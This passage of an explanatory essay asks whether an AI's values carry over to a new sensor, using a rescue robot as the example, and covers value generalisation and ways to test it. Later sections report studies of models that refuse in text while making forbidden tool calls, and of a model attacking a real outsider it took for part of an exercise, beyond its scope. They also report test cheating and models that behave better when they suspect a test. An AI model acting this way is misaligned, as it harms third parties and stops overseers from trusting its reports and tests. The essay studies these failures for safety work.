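3. It picks the examples with the highest scores and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently. It does the same for disagreements in the other direction.
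4. It repeats this until the two classifiers have settled on different concepts.

The engineers have to choose a minimum share of examples on which the classifiers must disagree. If they choose 10% and the robot has 1,000 unlabelled scenes, the classifiers have to disagree about 100 of them. But if only 20 scenes separate shape from breathing, the other 80 disagreements must be based on something else.

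The table shows results on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. The classifiers had labels only for the birds. The "worst group" is the combination of bird and background on which the bird classifier did worst.

| Method | Bird correct | Bird correct, worst group | Background correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
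| D-BAT, a rival method | 60.2% | 33.1% | 68.7% |
| DivDis, a rival method | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, at least 10% disagreement | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, at least 50% disagreement | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

With the higher setting, ACE learned to recognise backgrounds almost as well as birds, although nobody had labelled any backgrounds. In other tests, though, the 50% version did badly when the true share of disagreements was below 50%. Daniels and colleagues can estimate the right setting from unlabelled data, but they call their rule somewhat ad hoc.

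They also tested ACE on a problem closer to telling a person from a manikin. A language model had to distinguish outcomes that were really good from outcomes that only looked good because someone had tampered with the measurements. The best existing method did better on both datasets, but ACE came within 1% of it on one. Unlike that method, ACE did not use the measurements that might be false.

The researchers warn that two classifiers can satisfy the method by disagreeing about something irrelevant. A more important limitation for a new sensor is that the labelled and unlabelled data in these experiments were of the same kind, images with images or text with text. The robot's labelled footage contains no radio readings, so a classifier trained on it cannot learn to detect breathing under a slab. The engineers would need at least some labelled scenes that both sensors had recorded.

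### Asking, compromising and avoiding

Once the robot has separate candidate classifiers, a human can decide between them with one answer. The *HappyFaces* benchmark points out that this is more efficient than asking for the label of a single ambiguous image, since the answer tells the system which classifier to use from then on. The robot's operators can also say whether something that breathes but can't be seen should count as a person, even though they can't tell from an echo whether someone is under the slab.

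The answer depends on how the robot words the question, though. "May I clear a small moving obstruction?" and "May I push aside something that could be a child?" might describe the same echo. Armstrong worries that an AI which can predict the answer to each wording is in effect choosing its own goal and getting a human to approve it. He suggests training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but he expects that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually find ways to manipulate that the examples don't cover.

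When nobody is available to answer, the robot can look for a compromise between its candidate values. On AXRP, Armstrong suggested adding up their logarithms, which builds in diminishing returns. Suppose the robot has ten hours of power to divide between visible shapes and hidden breathing, and each candidate's value is the number of hours it gets. With a simple average, every division scores 5, including one that gives the buried people no time. With logarithms, the best division is five hours each. For example, log 5 + log 5 is greater than log 9 + log 1.

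Armstrong called this a "placeholder" for a full method and agreed that it breaks down when two values are directly opposed. The robot could easily face such a case. If "person" means "human shape", whatever is moving under the slab is debris, and the robot gains by shoving it aside. But if "person" means something that breathes, shoving it aside could kill someone. There is no sensible compromise between the two, so the robot has to consider how bad each mistake would be.

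An older proposal does this systematically. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind, and keep it if it leads to good behaviour there. So if R is a possible intended reward,

P(written reward | R) ∝ exp(β × S)

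where S is how much an agent that follows the written reward would earn in training if R were the true measure, and β reflects how carefully the designer chose. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each possible R.

The best-known example in "Inverse Reward Design" is an agent that crosses a grid of grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, and there was none in training, so the written reward gives the agent no evidence about whether lava is worth +10 or −1,000. The agent remains uncertain, so it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava.

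For the rescue robot, breathing under a slab is like the lava. Driving over the slab could kill someone, so a robot that always plans for the worst keeps off. But digging might also be bad, for example if it wastes power or brings down a wall, so the robot doesn't dig either, and the buried person isn't rescued. After a change of sensor, every reading is unfamiliar, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would hardly move.

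The 2017 experiments used small grid worlds. In a 2018 follow-up, the agent asked its designer to choose between possible reward functions, picking the questions whose answers would be most informative. Armstrong regards his proposal as close to inverse reward design. In his version, the robot would become cautious only when the candidate rewards differ, and more cautious the more they differ, so it should be able to act normally in most of the rubble. One commenter on his work agreed that such measures of uncertainty prevent many failures, but warned against expecting them to detect every bad situation in advance. If none of the robot's candidate rewards accounts for people whose hearts have just stopped, they will all assign no value to a still, silent body, and the robot won't become cautious.

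### Can an AI learn to extend its own values?

Armstrong returned to the problem in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), calling it value generalisation and proposing that a small research team work on its three components. The AI would have to notice when a situation is new in a way that affects its values, work out which concepts are relevant, and extend its values to the new case. The first ability alone would help the rescue robot, because it could then stop and call an operator.

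He distinguishes three ways for a system to generalise:

- In naive generalisation, it applies its existing categories to new cases unchanged. A camera robot that treats anything without a face as rubble does this.
- In guided generalisation, humans keep correcting it. The robot's engineers add manikins to the training data after it rescues one, then rabbits, then sleeping dogs.
- In explicit generalisation, the system extends the concept itself, roughly as a person would. It might reason that a breathing body under a slab has what mattered about the people in the footage.

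Philosophers do something similar when they test a definition of knowledge or right action against unusual cases and revise it, as *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes.

Armstrong's most useful point for a change of sensor is that an AI uses concepts both to predict what will happen and to define what it values. It can drop a predictive concept when it finds a better one, as physicists dropped the ether. If the radio model predicts echoes best with "rhythmic source of a certain size", the AI no longer needs "human" for prediction. But if its values refer to humans, some concept or mixture of concepts must still stand for them, even if it no longer helps with prediction. Radio readings can correct the AI's predictions but not its decisions about whom to value. Armstrong wants to build AIs that link the two uses, so that whenever the predictive concept changes, the AI looks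 for the best new match for the valued one. De Blanc's matching of old and new states was an early attempt at such a rule.

Some of Armstrong's claims about current AI are out of date. He argues that language models mostly recombine their training data, and that AI feels about as close to general intelligence as it did in 2022. But by late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and those proofs were not in anyone's training data. He also says that fully autonomous cars don't exist. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, although their operators have remote staff who advise the cars when needed, which is a kind of guided generalisation.

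Armstrong based his own test on a story about Diogenes, the ancient philosopher who is supposed to have answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described such a scene to a Claude model without mentioning a chicken, calling the creature a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow", and the model concluded that it was human. He accepts that the description was misleading, and says that this was the point, since a capable AI should question a suspicious description. But he doesn't report asking any people, and many would probably have given the same answer. A commenter added that anyone looking at a real chicken has far more information than a few words contain, which is a good reason to give the rescue robot's planner more than a one-line summary of an echo.

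Others think the main problem is already solved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that we can now convey to a computer what our words mean and what we actually prefer. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that training on vast amounts of human writing plausibly gives AIs many human-like qualities, and a commenter on Armstrong's posts expects their values to extend to new situations about as well as ours do. This reply is strong where language is concerned, since today's models can easily explain why a faint breathing signal in rubble calls for a rescue.

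Armstrong argues that an AI can know what humans would want and still not pursue it. Xiao and colleagues' work supports him, since they found that a model could identify a hazardous object in a picture and still help when it shouldn't. Another commenter mentioned that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated so widely in tests that the evaluator METR could not measure its abilities. A radio encoder trained only on echoes gets no benefit from human writing.

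A more modest approach is to leave the AI less to extrapolate. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training on a wider range of situations. It also points out that "unfamiliar" is too crude a category, because how far a new case is from the training data, and in what way, matters. A volunteer in a new posture differs only a little from the robot's training data, while a child under concrete differs a lot. Engineers can add recordings of many postures, but they can't ethically bury children to record them, so the robot will still have to extrapolate in some cases.

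The commenters' hardest question was how anyone would verify that an AI had extended its values correctly. Armstrong replied that the AI would do so by construction if there were a good theory of generalisation and an algorithm that implemented it. Neither exists yet, so his reply describes what the research would have to achieve.

Asked whether value generalisation is safe, he answers "Not at all", because he doubts that anyone can build a system that generalises values without also making it better at generalising everything else. A robot that can work out what "person" means in radio data can probably work out many other things too. He would go ahead anyway, because he thinks AIs may become powerful without this ability but need it to become aligned, and that it is safer to add it while they are weak. The case for adding it early depends on AIs needing it for alignment. If ordinary training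 extends values well enough, the research would add capability for little benefit.

### Predicting values from other values

Extending a value may be easier if values depend on one another. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts by noting that we can predict the preferences of people we have never met. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never seen the cousin around scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. Similarly, someone who gets a flu vaccine usually values it because it makes flu less likely, not for its own sake.

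He expresses this in a formula. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to everything else the person values:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Here ¬x means that x doesn't happen. Suppose the rescue robot values a buried person's survival at 10,000 and their death at 0. Its radio reveals a narrow gap that lets air through the rubble and that no camera had ever shown. If the person has a 90% chance of surviving with the gap open and a 60% chance with it blocked, then blocking it has an impact of 6,000 − 9,000 = −3,000. The robot can therefore work out that it should leave the gap open, even though nobody has ever rewarded it for leaving gaps open.

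The formula also distinguishes signals from people. De Font-Reaulx specifies that P(x | o) should describe what would happen if someone made o occur, not what o reveals about its causes. A breathing echo is good evidence of a person, but producing one doesn't create a person or keep one alive. The echo's impact is therefore zero, and the robot would gain nothing by playing a recording of breathing into its own radar.

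He argues that standard methods for learning values from behaviour miss this structure because they record how much someone values an outcome but not why. A robot that watched a medic clear air gaps might conclude that open gaps are valuable in themselves and keep clearing them in empty rubble.

Valuing survival also helps with the casualty whose heart has just stopped. If the robot estimates a 10% chance that a medic will revive them, calling the medic is worth 1,000. But the calculation works only if the robot's model already contains the person and assigns a value to their survival. The robot can't use it to decide whether a chimpanzee or a digital copy of someone should count, since that is a question about intrinsic value.

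The paper doesn't test its argument or its formula on an AI system. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when someone's preferences rest on a false belief. A trapped man might wave the robot away because he thinks the ceiling is sound. If the radio shows that the ceiling is about to give way, the robot has to choose between what he wants and what he would want if he knew.

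## How can one test whether the caring has carried over?

A radio encoder can separate people from rubble perfectly and still leave a person with a value of 1, so the engineers would have to test the whole robot before sending it into a collapsed building. No standard test for this exists, and nobody has run the one proposed below.

### The same people through two sensors

The engineers build a test course that includes a mock collapse, with a slab resting on steel supports above a space where a volunteer can lie safely. If both sensors can detect the person in a scene, the robot goes through it twice, once with only its camera and once with only its radio. In the other scenes, only one sensor can detect the person, or the scene includes people who were missing from the paired data.

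| Scene | What the robot should do | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in the open, by camera and by radio | Stop and call for help both times | The radio isn't connected to the old value |
| Volunteer under the slab, by radio | Stop and call for help | The robot values human shapes in images |
| Child, wheelchair user or adult lying still, by radio | Stop and call for help | The paired data covered too few kinds of people |
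| Manikin or dripping pipe, by radio | Carry on | The robot stops for any shape or rhythm |
| Slab with nobody under it, by radio | Carry on | The robot stops for slabs |

A child sitting behind a plasterboard wall can stand in for a buried child, because the wall blocks the camera but not radio waves. Wheelchair users need their own trials because the chair's metal frame reflects these waves strongly and might mask the echo from the chest. The test also needs decoys that the robot should not stop for, since a robot that stopped for everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

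In each trial, the engineers measure recognition, valuation and action separately. For recognition, they record the probability the radio model assigns to a person being present. For valuation, they can read the value function's output or, if the system has no such number, find it by gradually raising the reward for continuing down the corridor until the robot stops turning aside. In the toy example at the start, the robot with the camera turns aside until the reward reaches 9, while the robot with the unfitted radio encoder does so only until it reaches 1.

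A lower figure may mean only that the robot is less sure a person is there, not that it values the person less. The engineers should therefore divide each figure by the robot's probability that a person is there before comparing the sensors.

The robot's actions are harder to test safely. A manikin can't stand in for a person, because a robot that recognises a manikin is right to drive on. The engineers need a real volunteer, with a steel barrier that would stop the robot in time. They should also log every command that the planner sends to the wheels, because an emergency brake could stop the robot even if the planner kept sending commands to drive forward.

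The chance that the robot protects a person is then

P(protected) = P(recognised) × P(valued | recognised) × P(acts | recognised and valued)

If the three rates are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, their product is about 0.90, so the robot fails about one person in ten even though each rate is high. A perfect radio model would raise the product only to 0.92, so the engineers would do better to start with valuation. The overall success rate could be higher than 0.90, because the robot might stop for reasons unrelated to the person. Such stops would also show up in the trials with an empty slab.

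### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the robot protects the person in all 300 trials of one kind. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the engineers can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So a robot that fails 1% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score.

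It is hard to make the trials independent. If the engineers test the robot with ten volunteers, 30 times each, they have 300 trials but only ten people. A robot that always misses people with a certain build will fail all 30 trials with such a person, but the engineers won't discover this flaw if none of the ten has that build.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the engineers can't rule out |
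|---|---|
| 300 people, once each | 1% of people |
| 20 children among those 300 people | 14% of children |
| 10 people, 30 times each | 26% of people, if the robot always misses certain people |

The engineers would therefore need to test the AI on about 300 different children to make the same claim about children that they can make about people in general. They would need as many wheelchair users to make it about that group.

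Comparing the two sensors on the same people takes fewer trials, because each person serves as their own control. Suppose the robot protects 196 of 200 volunteers in the open when it uses the camera and 188 when it uses radio. The comparison depends on the people it protects with only one of the sensors, say ten with only the camera and two with only radio. If the sensors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that something was lost with the change of sensor, even though both success rates are above 90%.

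### What can the robot's internal codes add?

Behavioural trials cover only the scenes the engineers thought of, and the robot may do the right thing for the wrong reason. Examining its internal codes can help explain what it did.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a network's codes. Engineers can train one to tell people from rubble using camera codes, then apply it unchanged to radio codes. If it still works, the two encoders probably represent people in the same way. In the toy example, the probe would label every person detected by radio as rubble, which would reveal the swapped coordinates before the robot drove anywhere.

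A new probe trained on the radio codes would be less useful because, like the "human" label on the operator's screen, it could be right every time without showing that the robot values people.

Engineers can find out what the value function depends on by altering the codes. Suppose they have corrected the radio encoder, so that bare rubble has the code (0.1, 0.9) and a value of 1. Adding (0.8, −0.8) to that code turns it into the code for a person, (0.9, 0.1). The value should rise to 9, and the robot should turn aside even though the rubble is empty. If the value rises but the robot drives on, the fault is somewhere between the value function and the wheels. If the value doesn't change, the value function depends on something else.

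They can also do the reverse and remove "person" from the code for a real casualty. If the robot still stops, it may be responding to the slab rather than the person. In both cases they need to try changes of the same size in other directions, as *MMALIGNER* did with refusals, because any large disturbance might make a robot stop. A large change can also produce a code that no real scene would, and the robot's response to such a code reveals little about how it would behave in a rescue.

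### Why test each stage separately?

In two well-documented crashes, a machine succeeded at one stage and failed at the next. Neither crash involved a change of sensor, so they aren't evidence about whether a value survives one.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing a road outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car.

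The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it delayed braking for one second because its designers had worried about false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

This car would have passed a test of whether its sensors detected an obstacle. Better classification might have saved Herzberg by predicting her path earlier, but the one-second delay would have remained for the next emergency. The rescue robot's engineers should also record how its classification changes over time. If the radio model reports a person in six readings out of ten, a test that counts only the best reading will record a success, even though the planner may never treat the person as present for long enough to change course.

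In October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. They found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and so had followed its rule of moving out of traffic. One camera still showed the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track her.

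Pulling over was dangerous here because the software had no record of a person under the car, though it is sensible after most minor collisions. The car would have passed a test that ended when it first stopped. The rescue robot's trials should therefore continue after the robot stops. Its body might block the antenna once it is close to a casualty, so the engineers should check that it still acts as if the person is there when the echo fades.

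### Why isn't it enough to ask?

If a language model does the robot's planning, the engineers could run a much easier test: describe an echo of someone breathing under a slab and ask the model what the robot should do. Today's models would almost certainly give a good answer, but their actions may not match it.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared refusals in text with attempted tool calls, which are commands to other software, in six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The researchers set up mock tools with invented sensitive records in six fields, including medicine, finance and law. In each field, they made seven requests for data that the model should not retrieve and two legitimate requests. They tested three versions of the model's standing instructions: one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. This gave 17,420 usable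 runs. They used fixed rules to determine whether the model had attempted a forbidden call, and separately checked its final text for a refusal.

All six models sometimes refused in text while making a forbidden tool call. Under the instructions that stressed safety, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs with harmful requests. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. The rate was 7% for Claude and 34% to 53% for the other four models.

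Some of these refusals may have been sincere but too late. The tool calls come before the final text, so a model might retrieve the records, realise what they are and then decline to pass them on. A rescue robot that acted in the same order would drive over the slab and then report that it shouldn't have.

Three further results bear on the design of the robot's test:

- Inaction can look like safety. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other models managed 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The robot's engineers should likewise separate the trials in which it drove from those in which it never moved.
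- Blocking forbidden calls didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted them, although the study could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. An emergency brake might similarly prevent injuries without changing what the planner tries to do.
- The instructions made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when they stressed safety and in 16% when they encouraged tool use. A robot that protects everyone in a calm exercise should repeat the test under orders to hurry.

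Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly rewards good text and doesn't fully carry over to the choice of tool calls. They present this as a hypothesis, since they measured only behaviour. If they're right, a value can fail to carry over to a new kind of output as well as to a new kind of input.

They ran their tests in February 2026, and a more recent case shows a similar gap in newer models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. The model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs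 out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it might have attacked only because it took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulator. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

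After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16, it continued to attack or prepare an attack in all 25 trials. The information that someone would be hurt restrained the model far less than an explicit prohibition did. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

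Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. Engineers should therefore question a robot in several different wordings and compare every answer with what the robot does.

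### When the task distorts recognition

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them complete tasks, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

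This complicates the robot's test, because recognition may depend on what the robot stands to gain. A planner that needs to cross a slab might conclude that the rhythmic echo underneath is a dripping pipe. The engineers would miss this if they measured recognition only in scenes where nothing was at stake.

Testers can present the same echo twice, at the same distance and angle from the sensor, and change only the robot's route, so that the source of the echo is beside the route the first time and directly in its way the second. If the system puts the chance of a person at 60% in the first case and 5% in the second, the task has distorted its judgement. This mistake is possible when one large model both interprets the echo and plans the route. A simple radar network that feeds a fixed planner can't make it, because the network doesn't receive the route as input.

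All of these experiments used software and text, and none tested a model that had received a new sensor. But they do show that a model can receive correct information about a person and repeat it in its answers without changing what it does.

### What if the robot suspects a test?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, never did. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests, because they mentioned much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

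Counting such mentions is useful only if a model's written reasoning shows what it is considering, and that reasoning may become a less reliable guide. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let monitors catch an AI's misbehaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

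A model can think it may be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic has published little about the size or direction of the effect. In earlier experiments that Hobbhahn (2025) describes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

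Failures that barely lower a robot's test score can still be common in the field. Suppose the robot suspects a test in 96% of trials and always protects the person in those trials, but protects people only half the time when it suspects nothing. It will score 98% in testing and 50% in a real disaster. A run of 300 trials without a failure would also be less reassuring than before. Only about 12 of them would show how the robot behaves when it suspects nothing, and 12 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 22%.

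Simulated sensor data make this worse. Engineers can generate artificial echoes of thousands of buried children without endangering anyone, but the echoes may lack the noise of a real antenna, or fail to change correctly as the robot moves, and a capable model might notice. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two ways this could mislead the testers. The model might harm the simulated people because it thinks nobody is there, which would make it look worse than it is. It might also realise that its values are being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

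If a robot drives over someone after calling the scene a simulation, it would be risky to excuse the behaviour on those grounds. Mythos 5 wrongly treated a real person as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as unreal. A new sensor could make this error more likely. A model that learned about the world from camera footage, or about radio from artificial echoes, might mistake the first real echoes from a collapsed building for faulty test data.

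The engineers can reduce the problem by using real echoes from volunteers and by placing unannounced trials in the middle of ordinary exercises. They can also check the model's internals for signs of suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals because awareness of a test may not appear in its written reasoning. With that access, engineers could weaken the model's internal representation of "this is a test" and check whether the model still stops for the person under the slab.

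Even then, some failures may appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control of advanced AI should rest less on testing before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The rescue robot could at first search with its radio while a human operator approves every movement near a possible casualty. After each rescue, the engineers would compare where people were found with the commands the robot had proposed.
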